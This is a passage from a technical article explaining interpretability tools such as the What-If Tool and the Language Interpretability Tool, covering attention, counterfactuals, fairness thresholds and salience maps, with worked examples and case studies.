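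Attention made little difference to the network's performance on some tasks. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960. We can't learn much from shuffling the attention weights on such a task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer. They accept that their results should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation.

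Neither paper tested the kind of model in NLIZE. Jain and Wallace left out models that attend in both directions between two sentences, and named Parikh and colleagues' model as one of these. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only tasks with two possible labels. But Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed better with other measures of importance in simple networks that process each word separately, and the basic version of Parikh and colleagues' model also processes each word separately before it computes attention. A line to "green" in NLIZE therefore leads to the vector for that word alone, so it is easier to interpret than a similar line in a recurrent network.

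NLIZE users can also test what they see in the display by editing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the model would never have produced the edited weights for that sentence pair. But an edit does show how the classifier responds to those weights, and in the "heap" example it showed that alignment was only part of the problem.

### Attention in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now largely treat attention displays as a source of hypotheses that need testing, according to a review of the debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). Transformers, the networks behind present language models, compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, each in a unit called a head. Researchers can switch off a head and measure how much worse the model does. But if two heads do the same job, switching off either one has little effect,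 so both look unimportant.

Some work still offers attention as an explanation but also tests it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to show which sentences in a legal case led a model to predict that a particular law applies. The researchers then removed the sentences with the most attention and looked at how the predictions changed.

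Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made an edit similar to those in NLIZE, but across whole models. They increased the attention that small language models paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation, expecting this to help the models use earlier text. In the cases they checked, the attention weights on these words rose by 16–24%. Two models showed no significant improvement. A third did better with nearby text but worse with distant text, and a fourth seemed to get worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

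Inserting commas between clauses did help some of the models. Dangal and Shakya think this is because a new comma gives the network another position where it can compute, whereas extra attention only makes it rely more on the information already there. They checked the rise in attention only over short distances, and all the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

The words on the screen also don't always show what a head responds to. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers released an interactive tool for exploring heads, described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, an older model. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a", and the later head was responding partly to that information.

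Luger and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the text. The head seemed to connect a country with something that didn't belong to it, so they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the attention mostly stayed well above 0.08, with a median of 0.27.

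## The What-If Tool: editing data points and finding the closest case with another outcome

Google's What-If Tool treats the model as a black box, unlike NLIZE, which displays the internal values of one kind of language model. It works with models that assign classes or predict a number. Wexler and colleagues released it in September 2018 and published a paper on it the next year. The user supplies a trained model and some data, and can then edit any data point, find the most similar one with a different outcome, and compare how the model treats different groups of people.

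### Three tabs

The tool runs in a notebook or inside TensorBoard, Google's program for monitoring network training. Its Datapoint Editor tab shows each data point as a dot, and the user can position and colour the dots by any feature or by the model's score. Clicking a dot opens its values for editing. The Features tab shows summary statistics and a small chart for each feature, and it can list features with many missing values or very uneven distributions first.

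The Performance + Fairness tab reports the model's errors for the whole dataset and for slices, which are subsets defined by feature values, such as women over 60. Combining two features can reveal a problem that neither reveals alone. Wexler and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which three commercial image classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, a result hidden by the averages for women and for darker-skinned people. One of the tool's first demonstrations used a smile detector deliberately trained without pictures from one group of people, so that users could practise finding the gap.

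### Two ways to change one prediction

The paper's main example uses 1994 US census records. A neural network and a linear classifier each predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Wexler and colleagues loaded 500 records that neither model had seen in training and picked a person about whom the models disagreed.

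This person had a capital gain (a profit from selling something such as shares) of $3,411. The linear classifier predicted a high income, but the network's score was 0.336, below the cut-off of 0.5. When the user changes the capital gain to $20,000 and runs the model again, the network's score rises to 0.991. This might suggest that the network gives higher scores to people with larger capital gains.

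The user can also click a switch to find the nearest counterfactual, the most similar data point in the loaded dataset that the model classifies differently. For this person, it is someone slightly younger who works longer hours, and the network predicts a high income for them even though their capital gain is $0.

The curve for capital gain explains both results. The score dips, so a small capital gain counts against a person, while a large one counts in their favour and zero does neither. A possible reason, visible in the Features tab, is that 90% of the records have a capital gain of zero. Zero therefore covers nearly everybody, rich and poor, and the network has learned to give it little weight. In the Prospector case, most records likewise shared the average glucose value, and the model responded to it differently from nearby values. The linear classifier can't learn such a dip, because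 each extra dollar moves its sum by the same amount in the same direction.

The nearest counterfactual would have been weak evidence by itself because that person also worked longer hours, which alone could have changed the model's prediction. A better test is to set the first person's capital gain to zero and change nothing else.

### Computing a distance

The tool finds the most similar data point by adding up the differences in each feature, such as age or occupation. For a numeric feature, it divides the difference between two data points by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset. For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the two values match. Otherwise, it is the probability that two data points picked at random would share a value for that feature.

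Here is the calculation for two people like those in the census example. The capital gains come from the paper, and the other numbers are invented.

| Feature | Selected person | Other person | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 | 39 | 15 | 3/15 = 0.20 |
| Hours worked per week | 40 | 46 | 12 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Capital gain | 3,411 | 0 | 7,500 | 3,411/7,500 = 0.45 |
| All categorical features | | the same | | 0 |
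| Total | | | | 1.15 |

The $3,411 difference in gains adds less to the distance than the six-hour difference in work, because a few people with gains of up to $100,000 make the standard deviation very large.

Adding up the distances gives the L¹ norm, the tool's default. The user can also choose the L² norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, here 0.70. Suppose a third person works 12 hours more than the selected person and is otherwise identical. This person's distance from the selected person is 1 under both norms, which makes the third person the nearer of the two under L¹ but the farther under L². The choice of norm can therefore change which person the tool shows.

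Under the rule for categories, a difference in a feature with more possible values usually adds less to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual will differ in that feature more often. About two-thirds of the people in Google's census test data are men, so two random records have the same sex with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56, and a difference in sex adds 0.56 to the distance. If there were ten equally common occupations, two random records would share one with probability 0.1, and a difference in occupation would add only 0.1.

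Google's published examples fit this pattern. In the 2018 announcement, the nearest counterfactual differed only slightly in age from the selected person and had another occupation. Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a tutorial from the team that built the tool, uses a different person, whose counterfactual is slightly older and also has another occupation. Occupation may matter a great deal to these models, but the distance rule also makes it likely to be one of the differences.

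Users can replace the rule with their own when running the tool in a notebook. By default, the tool leaves out features that are different for every data point, such as images and long texts, according to Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Models that predict a number have no classes, so the tool looks for the most similar data point whose prediction differs by at least a set amount, which is one standard deviation of the predictions by default.

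### Finding a counterfactual and generating one

Wexler and colleagues took the word "counterfactual" from work on a different method. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted people to receive an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. Their example is a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have agreed at £45,000. No such applicant needs to exist in the bank's data, because an algorithm constructs the case by solving

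arg min over x' of max over λ of { λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x') }.

Here x is the real person, x' the constructed one, f the model and y' the score the person wanted. The first term grows as the model's score for x' moves away from y', and the second is the distance between x and x'. In practice, the program increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. This resembles an attack on an image classifier, since the model's weights stay fixed and the input changes.

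Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their score on the entrance exam (the LSAT) and their race. For each of five students, they looked for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the algorithm wasn't restricted to these values and produced races such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran it once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the answer closer to the student's real data. This version produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages were 2.7 and 3.7.

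Those strange grades came from measuring all the features on their raw scales, where a five-point change in the grade average counts the same as a five-point change in the exam score. Dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, solved the problem. With that rule, the answers did not change earlier grades. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and the race "white".

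That rule would fail on the census data. More than half of the people have a capital gain of zero, so the median and the median distance from it are both zero, and the formula divides by zero. The What-If Tool uses the standard deviation instead, which avoids this problem, although extreme values affect it much more.

A nearest counterfactual is always a real record, so it can't contain an impossible value such as a race of 0.3. But if the loaded data has no similar record with the other outcome, the nearest counterfactual might differ in six features, and the user won't know which of them mattered. A generated counterfactual can be very close to the original, but someone has to tell the algorithm which inputs are possible. Generating one can also require more access to the model. Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that works with the model's gradients, whereas the What-If Tool only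 compares outputs it already has.

Both methods can show that a feature matters more easily than they can show that it doesn't. The law school network depended on race, and the counterfactuals for the two black students showed this by changing their race to white. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only their exam scores. Someone who saw only those three might have concluded that the network ignored race, an inference Wachter and colleagues warn against. They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals instead of just the closest one. The What-If Tool highlights only the closest, but it can also plot every data point by its distance from the selected person, so users can find the next closest ones.

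### What ten points can skip

For each numeric feature, the tool can plot how the model's output changes with that feature, either for one data point (labeled a "partial dependence plot" in the tool) or averaged over the whole dataset (a "global partial dependence plot"). By default, it runs the model at ten equally spaced values between the feature's lowest and highest in the data and joins the results with lines.

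If capital gain runs from 0 to 100,000, the points are 11,111 apart. The first two are at 0 and 11,111, so the tool doesn't run the model on any value between them, including 3,411. Suppose a network gives someone a score of 0.6 with no capital gain, 0.3 with a gain of up to 5,000, and 0.99 with a gain of 10,000 or more. The default curve rises straight from 0.6 to 0.99 and stays there. It misses the dip to 0.3, so the network looks much like one that gives higher scores for larger gains.

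Users can set their own range, and between 0 and 10,000 the points are 1,111 apart, so four of them fall inside the dip. But users need a reason to zoom in on the first tenth of the chart. In the census example, the nearest counterfactual gives them one, because its capital gain of zero is hard to reconcile with a curve that only rises.

### Thresholds and cost ratios

A classifier with two possible answers gives the positive one when its score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The Performance + Fairness tab lets the user move this threshold and see how many false positives and false negatives result. Google PAIR's tutorial runs a linear classifier on 5,000 census records to predict who has a high income. At a threshold of 0.5, about 10% of its answers are false positives (people wrongly classified as having a high income) and 8% are false negatives (people with a high income whom the model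 misses).

Users set a cost ratio, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. A medical screening test should rarely miss a disease, and a false alarm may only lead to a second test, so the tutorial suggests a ratio of 0.25. It suggests 3 for a lock that recognises faces, which should rarely open for a stranger. When the user clicks "optimize threshold", the tool finds the threshold with the lowest total cost on the loaded data.

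We can work out what to expect if the scores are accurate probabilities. Call the cost ratio r, and suppose a case is truly positive with probability p. A positive answer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × r, and a negative answer has an expected cost of p. The positive answer is cheaper when

p > r/(1 + r).

The best threshold is 0.5 for a cost ratio of 1, 0.67 for a ratio of 2, 0.75 for the lock and 0.2 for the screening test.

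The tool chose a threshold of 0.4 for the census classifier with a ratio of 1, and 0.77 with a ratio of 2. One likely reason for the difference is that the scores aren't accurate probabilities. Another is chance, since many thresholds may do almost equally well on 5,000 records. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 left the accuracy at about 82%. Google PAIR advises checking the chosen threshold on more data before using it.

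### Five fairness strategies

After dividing the data into slices, a user can give each slice its own threshold. The tool has five buttons that set the thresholds automatically.

| Strategy | What the thresholds achieve |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | The lowest total cost with one threshold for everybody |
| Group thresholds | The lowest total cost within each group |
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group gets the positive answer |
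| Equal opportunity | The same share of the truly positive people in each group gets the positive answer |
| Equal accuracy | The same share of answers is correct in each group |

In *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay for the tool's website, Weinberger imagines a mortgage lender who consults five experts on fairness, each of whom favours a different button. The first doesn't care how many women get loans as long as the same rule applies to everyone. The second replies that women should have a lower threshold because the data may make them look like worse risks than they are, for example because maternity leave left gaps in their work history.

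Google PAIR's tutorial shows how much the choice can matter. If the census classifier decided who gets a loan, a threshold of 0.5 would approve 28% of the men and 10% of the women. The demographic parity button raises the men's threshold to 0.78 and lowers the women's to 0.12, so that 16% of each group get a loan. A woman with a score of 0.2 would now get a loan, while a man with a score of 0.7 would not. The tool tries every threshold for one group in steps of 0.01, finds the threshold that gives the other group the closest approval rate, and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost.

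Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully among men and at random among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If the groups repay their loans at different rates, even a model that predicts every repayment correctly would violate it.

### Checking the definition of equal opportunity

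Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative. Let Ŷ be the model's answer, Y the true outcome and A the group, with 1 as the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. The model satisfies equal opportunity if

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

A model passes this test if, among the people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. This share is the true positive rate. A perfect model always passes because it approves everyone who would repay in both groups.

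In the What-If Tool paper's list of strategies, Wexler and colleagues word it differently. They require groups to have similar percentages of correct predictions among the data points that the model predicted as positive. For a bank, this means that a similar share of approved applicants in each group must repay their loans. An invented example with 100 men and 100 women shows the difference.

| | Men | Women |
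|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved | 50 | 10 |
| Approved and would repay | 40 | 8 |
| Approved, as a share of all applicants | 50% | 10% |
| Approved, as a share of those who would repay | 80% | 40% |
| Would repay, as a share of those approved | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 86% |

This bank treats men and women equally by the paper's wording, since 80% of approved applicants in each group would repay. But it doesn't meet the original definition, because a woman who would repay is half as likely to get a loan as a man who would.

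In Weinberger's essay, the fourth expert gives the original definition, but the fifth describes the same strategy as making the system wrong equally often about the people it approves. Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier interactive page, uses the original definition throughout its explanation of the term. Wexler and colleagues cite Hardt's paper for their definition, so they probably meant the original one and made a slip. A user can find out what the button equalises by pressing it and reading the counts of correct and incorrect answers for each slice. The true positive rate is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives.

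These criteria suit a black-box tool because they depend only on the model's answers, the true outcomes and the groups. But Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical numbers for different reasons, so no test that uses only these three things can tell them apart, even if most people would call one fair and the other unfair.

A user can edit a data point, for example by changing a woman's recorded sex to male, and see whether the model would now approve the loan. If the decision changes, the model uses the recorded sex. Even if it doesn't, the model may still be inferring sex from features the user didn't edit, such as gaps in a work history.

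### A flat curve and a swapped measurement

Wexler and colleagues describe three cases in which people used the tool on their own models. In the first, a machine learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 data points and a model the company was already using. The researcher edited values by hand for a while and then looked at the curves. One feature should have mattered a lot, but its curve was flat for every data point the researcher checked.

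The individual curves were flat too, so opposite effects cancelling out couldn't explain the flat average. Either the model had learned to ignore the feature or the feature wasn't reaching it. The researcher read the code and found a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model during prediction, but not during training. The bug had been there for some time.

In the second case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's next reading on a health measure from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The engineer plotted the readings that each model had trained on and saw that in the first dataset the later reading was nearly always higher than the earlier one, which made no sense. The code that prepared the data had swapped the first and last readings.

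Suppose a patient's reading fell from 8 to 6. The model should have learned to predict 6 from 8, but the swapped data trained it to predict 8 from 6. The usual accuracy checks missed the fault because the same code had prepared the test data and made the same mistake there. "The model was just solving a different problem," the engineer said. The engineer found the fault by comparing two models and plotting their data, without editing anything.

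The tool's developers chose these cases, and no one tried to find the same bugs with other software. A simple program that shuffles each feature's values and measures the change in accuracy might also have caught the first bug, if it ran on the model in use. Still, both teams had missed the bugs with their existing methods.

### Officers and searches in Boston

In the third case, a group of MIT students wanted to know whether the Boston police were fair when they stopped and searched people. The city publishes records of more than 150,000 such encounters from 2011 to 2015. The students trained a linear classifier to predict whether the police would search or frisk a person. Its inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the name of the officer.

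The students examined encounters with scores near 0.5 and edited them to see what would change the prediction. They hadn't planned to study the officers, but for many encounters the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, date and time. They concluded that age, gender and race affected the prediction, as they had expected, but that the officer affected it most.

This is good evidence that their classifier uses the officer's identity. Changing only the officer in each record would have given better evidence, since the date and time were inputs too. The claim that the officer matters *most* is less well supported.

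A small edit can flip the model's answer when the score is near 0.5. In Google PAIR's census tutorial, raising a person's age from 42 to 48 moves the score from 0.472 to 0.510 and changes the answer, although age is far from the strongest feature in that model.

The other reason is the distance rule. If the records came from 500 equally busy officers and the tool treated their names as categories, two random encounters would have the same officer with probability 1/500. A different officer would therefore add only 0.002 to the distance, while a one-year difference in the person's age would add far more. So the tool would pick out records that differ only in the officer, even if changing the person's age or race would also have changed the model's answer. To rank the features, the students could have changed them one at a time across many records and compared how much the scores changed.

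The classifier's behavior doesn't by itself show how the police behave. Some officers may well search people more readily than others, but officers also have different jobs. One who looks for illegal guns will search more people than one who deals with noise complaints, even if both would act the same way in the same situation. The classifier can't separate these explanations. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes what a belief depends on, and that the belief may be false, as when someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. A fairer comparison would be between officers with the same duties, in the same area, at the same time of day. The records also leave out everyone the police didn't stop, so they can't show whether the stops themselves were fair.

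The students also used the equal opportunity strategy. They reported that white people had the most advantage and Hispanic people a slight one, while Black people had a slight disadvantage and Asian people a significant one. These results are hard to interpret, partly because Hardt and colleagues had good outcomes in mind, whereas the positive class here is being searched. The true positive rate is the share of searched people whom the classifier predicts as searched, so equal rates would mean it recognises searches equally well in each group. The classifier is also judged against the police's own decisions. If officers searched one group without good reason, a classifier that predicted all those searches would have a perfect true positive rate.

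### Fifteen months of user studies

Wexler and colleagues began with a simple prototype that let people edit a data point and rerun the model. They developed it over 15 months with feedback from several studies. Inside the company, four teams and eight individuals set up the tool with their own models, thought aloud while exploring them, and used it at work for two to three weeks before an interview. After the release, five beginners brought their own data to a workshop, and more than 70 people attended another at Harvard.

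Many users were new to partial dependence plots and counterfactuals, so the team added a lot of explanation to the screen. The team also made the tool less interactive. At first, moving a threshold slider immediately rearranged all the dots in the display. Users found the constant movement confusing, and it slowed the tool down, although designers usually recommend this kind of direct link. The team replaced the dots in that tab with tables of correct and incorrect answers and a curve of the error rates, which still update immediately but stay in place.

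Harley had the opposite experience with the digit canvas, where users were confused until the network responded to every stroke. The two findings are compatible because someone drawing a digit wants to see what the latest stroke did, while a user who moves a threshold wants to know how many errors there are now. That count is easier to read from a few numbers than from hundreds of moving dots.

These studies improved the design, but they didn't test whether the tool helped people understand their models. A study of Gamut, a Microsoft tool with similar features for one type of model, came closer to testing this.

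### Data limits and the tool's status in 2026

The tool keeps the data in the browser's memory, so users don't have to send confidential records to another company's server. This also limits how much data they can load. In 2019, Wexler and colleagues put the limit on an ordinary laptop at roughly 100,000 data points for a table with 10 to 100 features, or about 2,000 small images. Google PAIR later gave figures of hundreds of thousands of rows and only a few hundred images.

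People with more data have to load a sample, and the full data might contain a much closer counterfactual than the nearest one in the sample. Sampling also makes small slices smaller. If 1% of the people in a table belong to some group, a sample of 500 will have about five of them, and a single wrong prediction will change that group's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Google no longer develops the What-If Tool. In Issavedr's *No datapoints are loaded*, a discussion of a fault in the tool that began in 2022 on the code-sharing site GitHub, Wexler eventually replied that the team had moved on to a newer and more flexible program, the Learning Interpretability Tool. The release notes for TensorBoard 2.13 describe the What-If Tool as "unsupported" and direct users to the same replacement. The last release, version 1.8.1, dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool*,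 and was still the latest on PyPI's *witwidget* page in November 2026. The package can still be downloaded, but it may not run everywhere. One user in the GitHub discussion had to install an older version of another package before the tool's interface would appear in a notebook, though at the time the tool still worked in Colab, Google's online notebook service.

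## The Language Interpretability Tool: editing text and generating variants

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which succeeded the What-If Tool, started out as a tool for text. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) presented it in *The Language Interpretability Tool* as a way to explain single predictions, measure accuracy on a whole dataset and create altered inputs in one program.

### Linked panels and side-by-side comparison

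LIT runs in a browser and divides the screen into panels. One lists the texts in the dataset, one lets the user edit a text, and one plots the texts so that those the model represents similarly are close together. Others show the model's predictions and accuracy. Selecting texts in one panel selects them in the others. If the user draws a loop around 20 film reviews in the plot, the accuracy table also shows the model's accuracy on those 20, and clicking on one review opens it in the editor.

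When a user edits a text, LIT adds the edited version to the dataset as a new data point and keeps the original. The user can "pin" the original to see both texts and their predictions side by side. LIT can also show two models side by side on the same text. To find texts worth comparing, the user opens a table that counts how often the two models gave each combination of labels, and clicks on a cell where they disagree.

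LIT supports models that classify texts, predict a number, tag words or phrases (for instance, marking people's names) or generate text. To connect a model, a developer writes a short piece of Python code that describes the model's inputs and outputs and includes a function that returns its predictions. If the code returns only predictions, LIT treats the model as a black box. If it also returns attention weights or gradients, LIT adds panels that use them. LIT's 2021 guide, *Components and Features*, described the support for text generation as less mature than the support for classification.

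### Six ways to alter a text

Users can edit a text by hand or have a program generate variants. Here are invented variants of "This film is not great", a negative review.

| Method | Possible variant | What stays the same | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual edit | This film is not great but superb. | whatever the user leaves alone | positive |
| Word replacer | This film is not terrible. | all the other words | debatable |
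| Scrambler | great film not This is | the words, but not their order | none |
| Back-translation | This movie isn't very good. | roughly the meaning | negative |
| HotFlip | This film is truly great. | all but one or a few words | positive |
| Ablation Flip | This film is great. | the order of the remaining words | positive |

Manual edits give users the most control, because they can keep the sentence grammatical and change only the part their hypothesis concerns. But manual edits are slow, and users only try the changes they think of.

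The word replacer applies a rule such as "great -> terrible" to every selected text that contains the word. It doesn't check the context, so "a great deal of violence" becomes "a terrible deal of violence". The original label may also be wrong for the new text. The *UI Guide* from PAIR, the Google team behind LIT, advises users to correct the label before adding such a variant to the dataset. Otherwise, a correct prediction of "negative" for "this movie is terrible" will count as an error.

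The scrambler puts the words in random order, which tests whether a model uses word order. The basic version of the model in NLIZE would give every scramble the same score. If another model's answer changes, it's hard to say what the right answer is, since a scrambled sentence may not mean anything.

Back-translation works as it does in NLIZE's companion library, and it too can change several words at once. It may also lose nuance, for example by turning "not great" into "bad".

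HotFlip looks for a small substitution that changes the model's answer. It works on tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes, and needs the model's gradients. Suppose ŷ is the score for the predicted label, x_i is the vector of token i, and v is the vector of a possible replacement. The estimated change in the score is

(v − x_i) · ∇_(x_i) ŷ.

The gradient ∇_(x_i) ŷ is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the token's vector. In a made-up negative review, the vector for "actress" is (1, 1) and the gradient of the "negative" score is (0.2, 0).

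| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change in the "negative" score |
|---|---|---|
| actor | (1, −1) | 0 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0 = 0 |
| newcomer | (2, 1) | 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0 = 0.2 |
| marvel | (−2, 0) | (−3) × 0.2 + (−1) × 0 = −0.6 |

Of these three, "marvel" is the most promising replacement. The estimate can be poor because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a word is a large one, so the program has to run the model on the new text to see whether the label changes. The new text may be ungrammatical. The new label may also be correct for the new text, in which case HotFlip hasn't found a mistake.

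Ablation Flip deletes tokens until the model's answer changes. It doesn't need gradients, so it works with a black-box model, but deleting a word like "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence.

### How a salience map is computed

For text, a salience map shades each token, which can help a user decide what to edit. LIT's simplest method, the gradient norm, uses the same gradient as HotFlip:

S(i) ∝ ‖∇_(x_i) ŷ‖₂.

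The salience S(i) of token i is proportional to the length of its gradient. For "actress" in the example, the length is √(0.2² + 0²) = 0.2. This length is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the token's vector moves slightly in any direction. The map shades tokens with higher salience in darker purple. Salience has no sign, so a dark token may support the prediction or count against it.

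A second method, gradient-dot-input, multiplies the token's vector by the gradient:

S(i) ∝ x_i · ∇_(x_i) ŷ.

For "actress", this gives 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.2. The positive sign suggests that the word supports the "negative" label and that the score would fall without it. LIT also offers LIME, which deletes words from a text to make altered copies, then fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. LIME needs no gradients but is slower, and its results are noisier for long texts.

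### From a shaded word to an edit

Tenney and colleagues' first case study shows the intended sequence. They loaded sentences from film reviews and a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to see how well the classifier handled negation. Using LIT's search, they found 56 sentences containing "not", and the classifier got all of them right. That is encouraging, but a classifier with a 5% error rate on such sentences would still get all 56 right about 6% of the time. A classifier might also get some of the sentences right while ignoring "not".

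They then picked a negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important, so they edited those words. Removing "not" produced a strongly positive prediction. Putting "not" back and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" produced a mildly positive one.

The second edit is more informative. A classifier that added up a fixed score for each word could label the original and the first edit correctly by giving "not" a large negative score. To label "not the worst" as positive too, it would have to give "worst" a higher score than "ultimate". The effect of "not" on this classifier therefore probably depends on the words that follow it, at least in this sentence. The map alone couldn't have shown that, because it only marked the two words as influential.

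### When the map and the edit disagree

In PAIR's LIT tutorial *Salience Maps for Text*, a small classifier labelled a sentence about an actress's performance as negative. Two gradient-based salience methods gave "actress" and "her" significant weight, which suggested that the classifier might be using the performer's gender. But when the user replaced those words with "actor" and "his", the label stayed the same and the score hardly changed.

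The invented vectors show how this can happen. "Actress" has a salience of 0.2, but the estimated effect of changing it to "actor" is zero because the two vectors differ only in their second number and the score responds only to the first. The map measures sensitivity to any small movement of the vector, while the edit tests only one. The real classifier may have responded to the mention of a performer of either gender. Replacing "actress" with "director" would test this.

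PAIR concluded that the classifier wasn't behaving in a sexist way on this example. That conclusion is reasonable, although the user changed two words at once and their effects could have cancelled each other out.

Editing a word can also change the model's score a lot even when the map leaves that word pale. Suppose the score includes the term min(1, s), where s measures how negative a word is, and "tedious" has an s of 3. A slight change in s leaves the term at 1, so the gradient is zero and the word seems irrelevant, but deleting the word would reduce the term to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

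LIT's integrated gradients method addresses this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between a baseline, usually a vector of zeros, and the word's real vector. It then multiplies the average by the distance between the two. In this example, the gradient is 1 while s is below 1 and 0 afterwards, so its average between 0 and 3 is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, the full effect of the word. The method requires more computation, and Bau Lab's course notes *Week 7* point out that the intermediate vectors may not correspond to any real word.

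Even a correct saliency map leaves out much of what a model does. In another of PAIR's examples, replacing "tedious" with "exciting" in "a sometimes tedious film" changed the label from negative to positive but barely changed the gradient norm map. Tenney and colleagues also show two classifiers giving the same sentence different labels, although both classifiers' maps highlighted the same words.

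### Pronouns and a faulty summary

The second case study in the original paper looked for gender bias in a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from Winogender, a dataset in which each sentence contains a person identified by occupation, another participant and a pronoun. In a sentence like "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair," the pronoun refers to the technician whether it is "she" or "he".

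Tenney and colleagues selected the occupations in which fewer than 25% of US workers were women, then split the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the correct answer was the occupation, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones.

Splitting by correct answer matters because a biased model can be right for the wrong reason. Suppose the percentages were reversed when the correct answer was the other participant, so that the model got 37.5% of the male pronouns and 83% of the female ones right. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, its accuracy would be about 60% for each gender, and the bias would not show in the averages. But with each further split, each percentage is based on fewer sentences.

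In the third case study, T5, a Google model that generates text, mistakenly wrote in a news summary that the cricketer Alastair Cook had lost the captaincy to a "former captain". LIT showed that the model had given a probability of 28.7% to "by", the word that introduced the wrong phrase. To find out why, Tenney and colleagues retrieved the 25 training examples that the model represented most similarly. "Captain" appeared in them 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" 3 times, which they took as evidence that the training data had encouraged the phrase.

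This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the other two cases. The search picks examples because they resemble the text, so it would probably find many articles about captains regardless of what caused the mistake. Retraining the model without those 25 articles would test the explanation directly, but it would take a lot of computation. An easier test would be to edit the source article, for instance by changing the sport, and see whether the phrase came back.

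### Shading the parts of a prompt

A classifier gives one label, but a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens, and its prompt may contain thousands. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, extended LIT's maps to such models. The user clicks on part of the answer, and the tool shades the earlier text by its influence on that part. For a set T of selected tokens, the gradient norm version computes

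S(i) = ‖∇_(x_i) Σ over t in T of −log p(y_t | all tokens before y_t)‖₂.

Here p is the probability the model gives to token y_t. The sum is a loss, which is small when the model gives the selected text a high probability. The user can also type a different answer and see which parts of the prompt most affect its probability.

Thousands of separately shaded tokens would be hard to read, so the tool can add up the salience scores for each word, sentence or paragraph. This favours long passages. A sentence of 20 tokens that score 0.02 each gets 0.40, while a sentence of three tokens that score 0.10 each gets 0.30. Tenney and colleagues didn't find this to be a major problem in their examples, but they call that evidence anecdotal.

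The main example is a prompt for judging whether a diner will like a dish. It contains three worked examples. One mistakenly recommends onion soup to a diner who dislikes onions, even after noting that the soup contains them. The developer tries the prompt on a diner who likes cheese, can't eat eggs and is considering a quiche. Google's Gemma model outputs, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying."

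When the developer selects this recommendation, the map strongly shades the sentence about onions. That sentence is correct, but the faulty recommendation comes right after it, so the developer notices the mistake. In Google's walkthrough of the same example, changing the soup recommendation to "Avoid" makes the model tell the diner to avoid the quiche. This result is good evidence that the faulty line caused the bad advice in this case. In such a short prompt, careful proofreading would also have found the mistake.

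The corrected answer was still flawed because it described eggs and cheese as things the diner doesn't like. The developer added two principles to the prompt, asking for brevity and for clear advice about dietary restrictions. The model then replied that the diner can't eat eggs and that the dish was unsuitable. The map shaded the principle about dietary restrictions, which Google took as a further sign that the model was answering for the right reason. Removing that principle and running the prompt again would be a better check, especially since the developer had added both principles at once.

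In another example, Gemma set up a school maths problem with the right numbers but miscalculated. The map was spread evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt, so the developer guessed that the calculation notes in those answers were distracting the model and removed the notes. The new map focused on the relevant numbers, but the result was still wrong.

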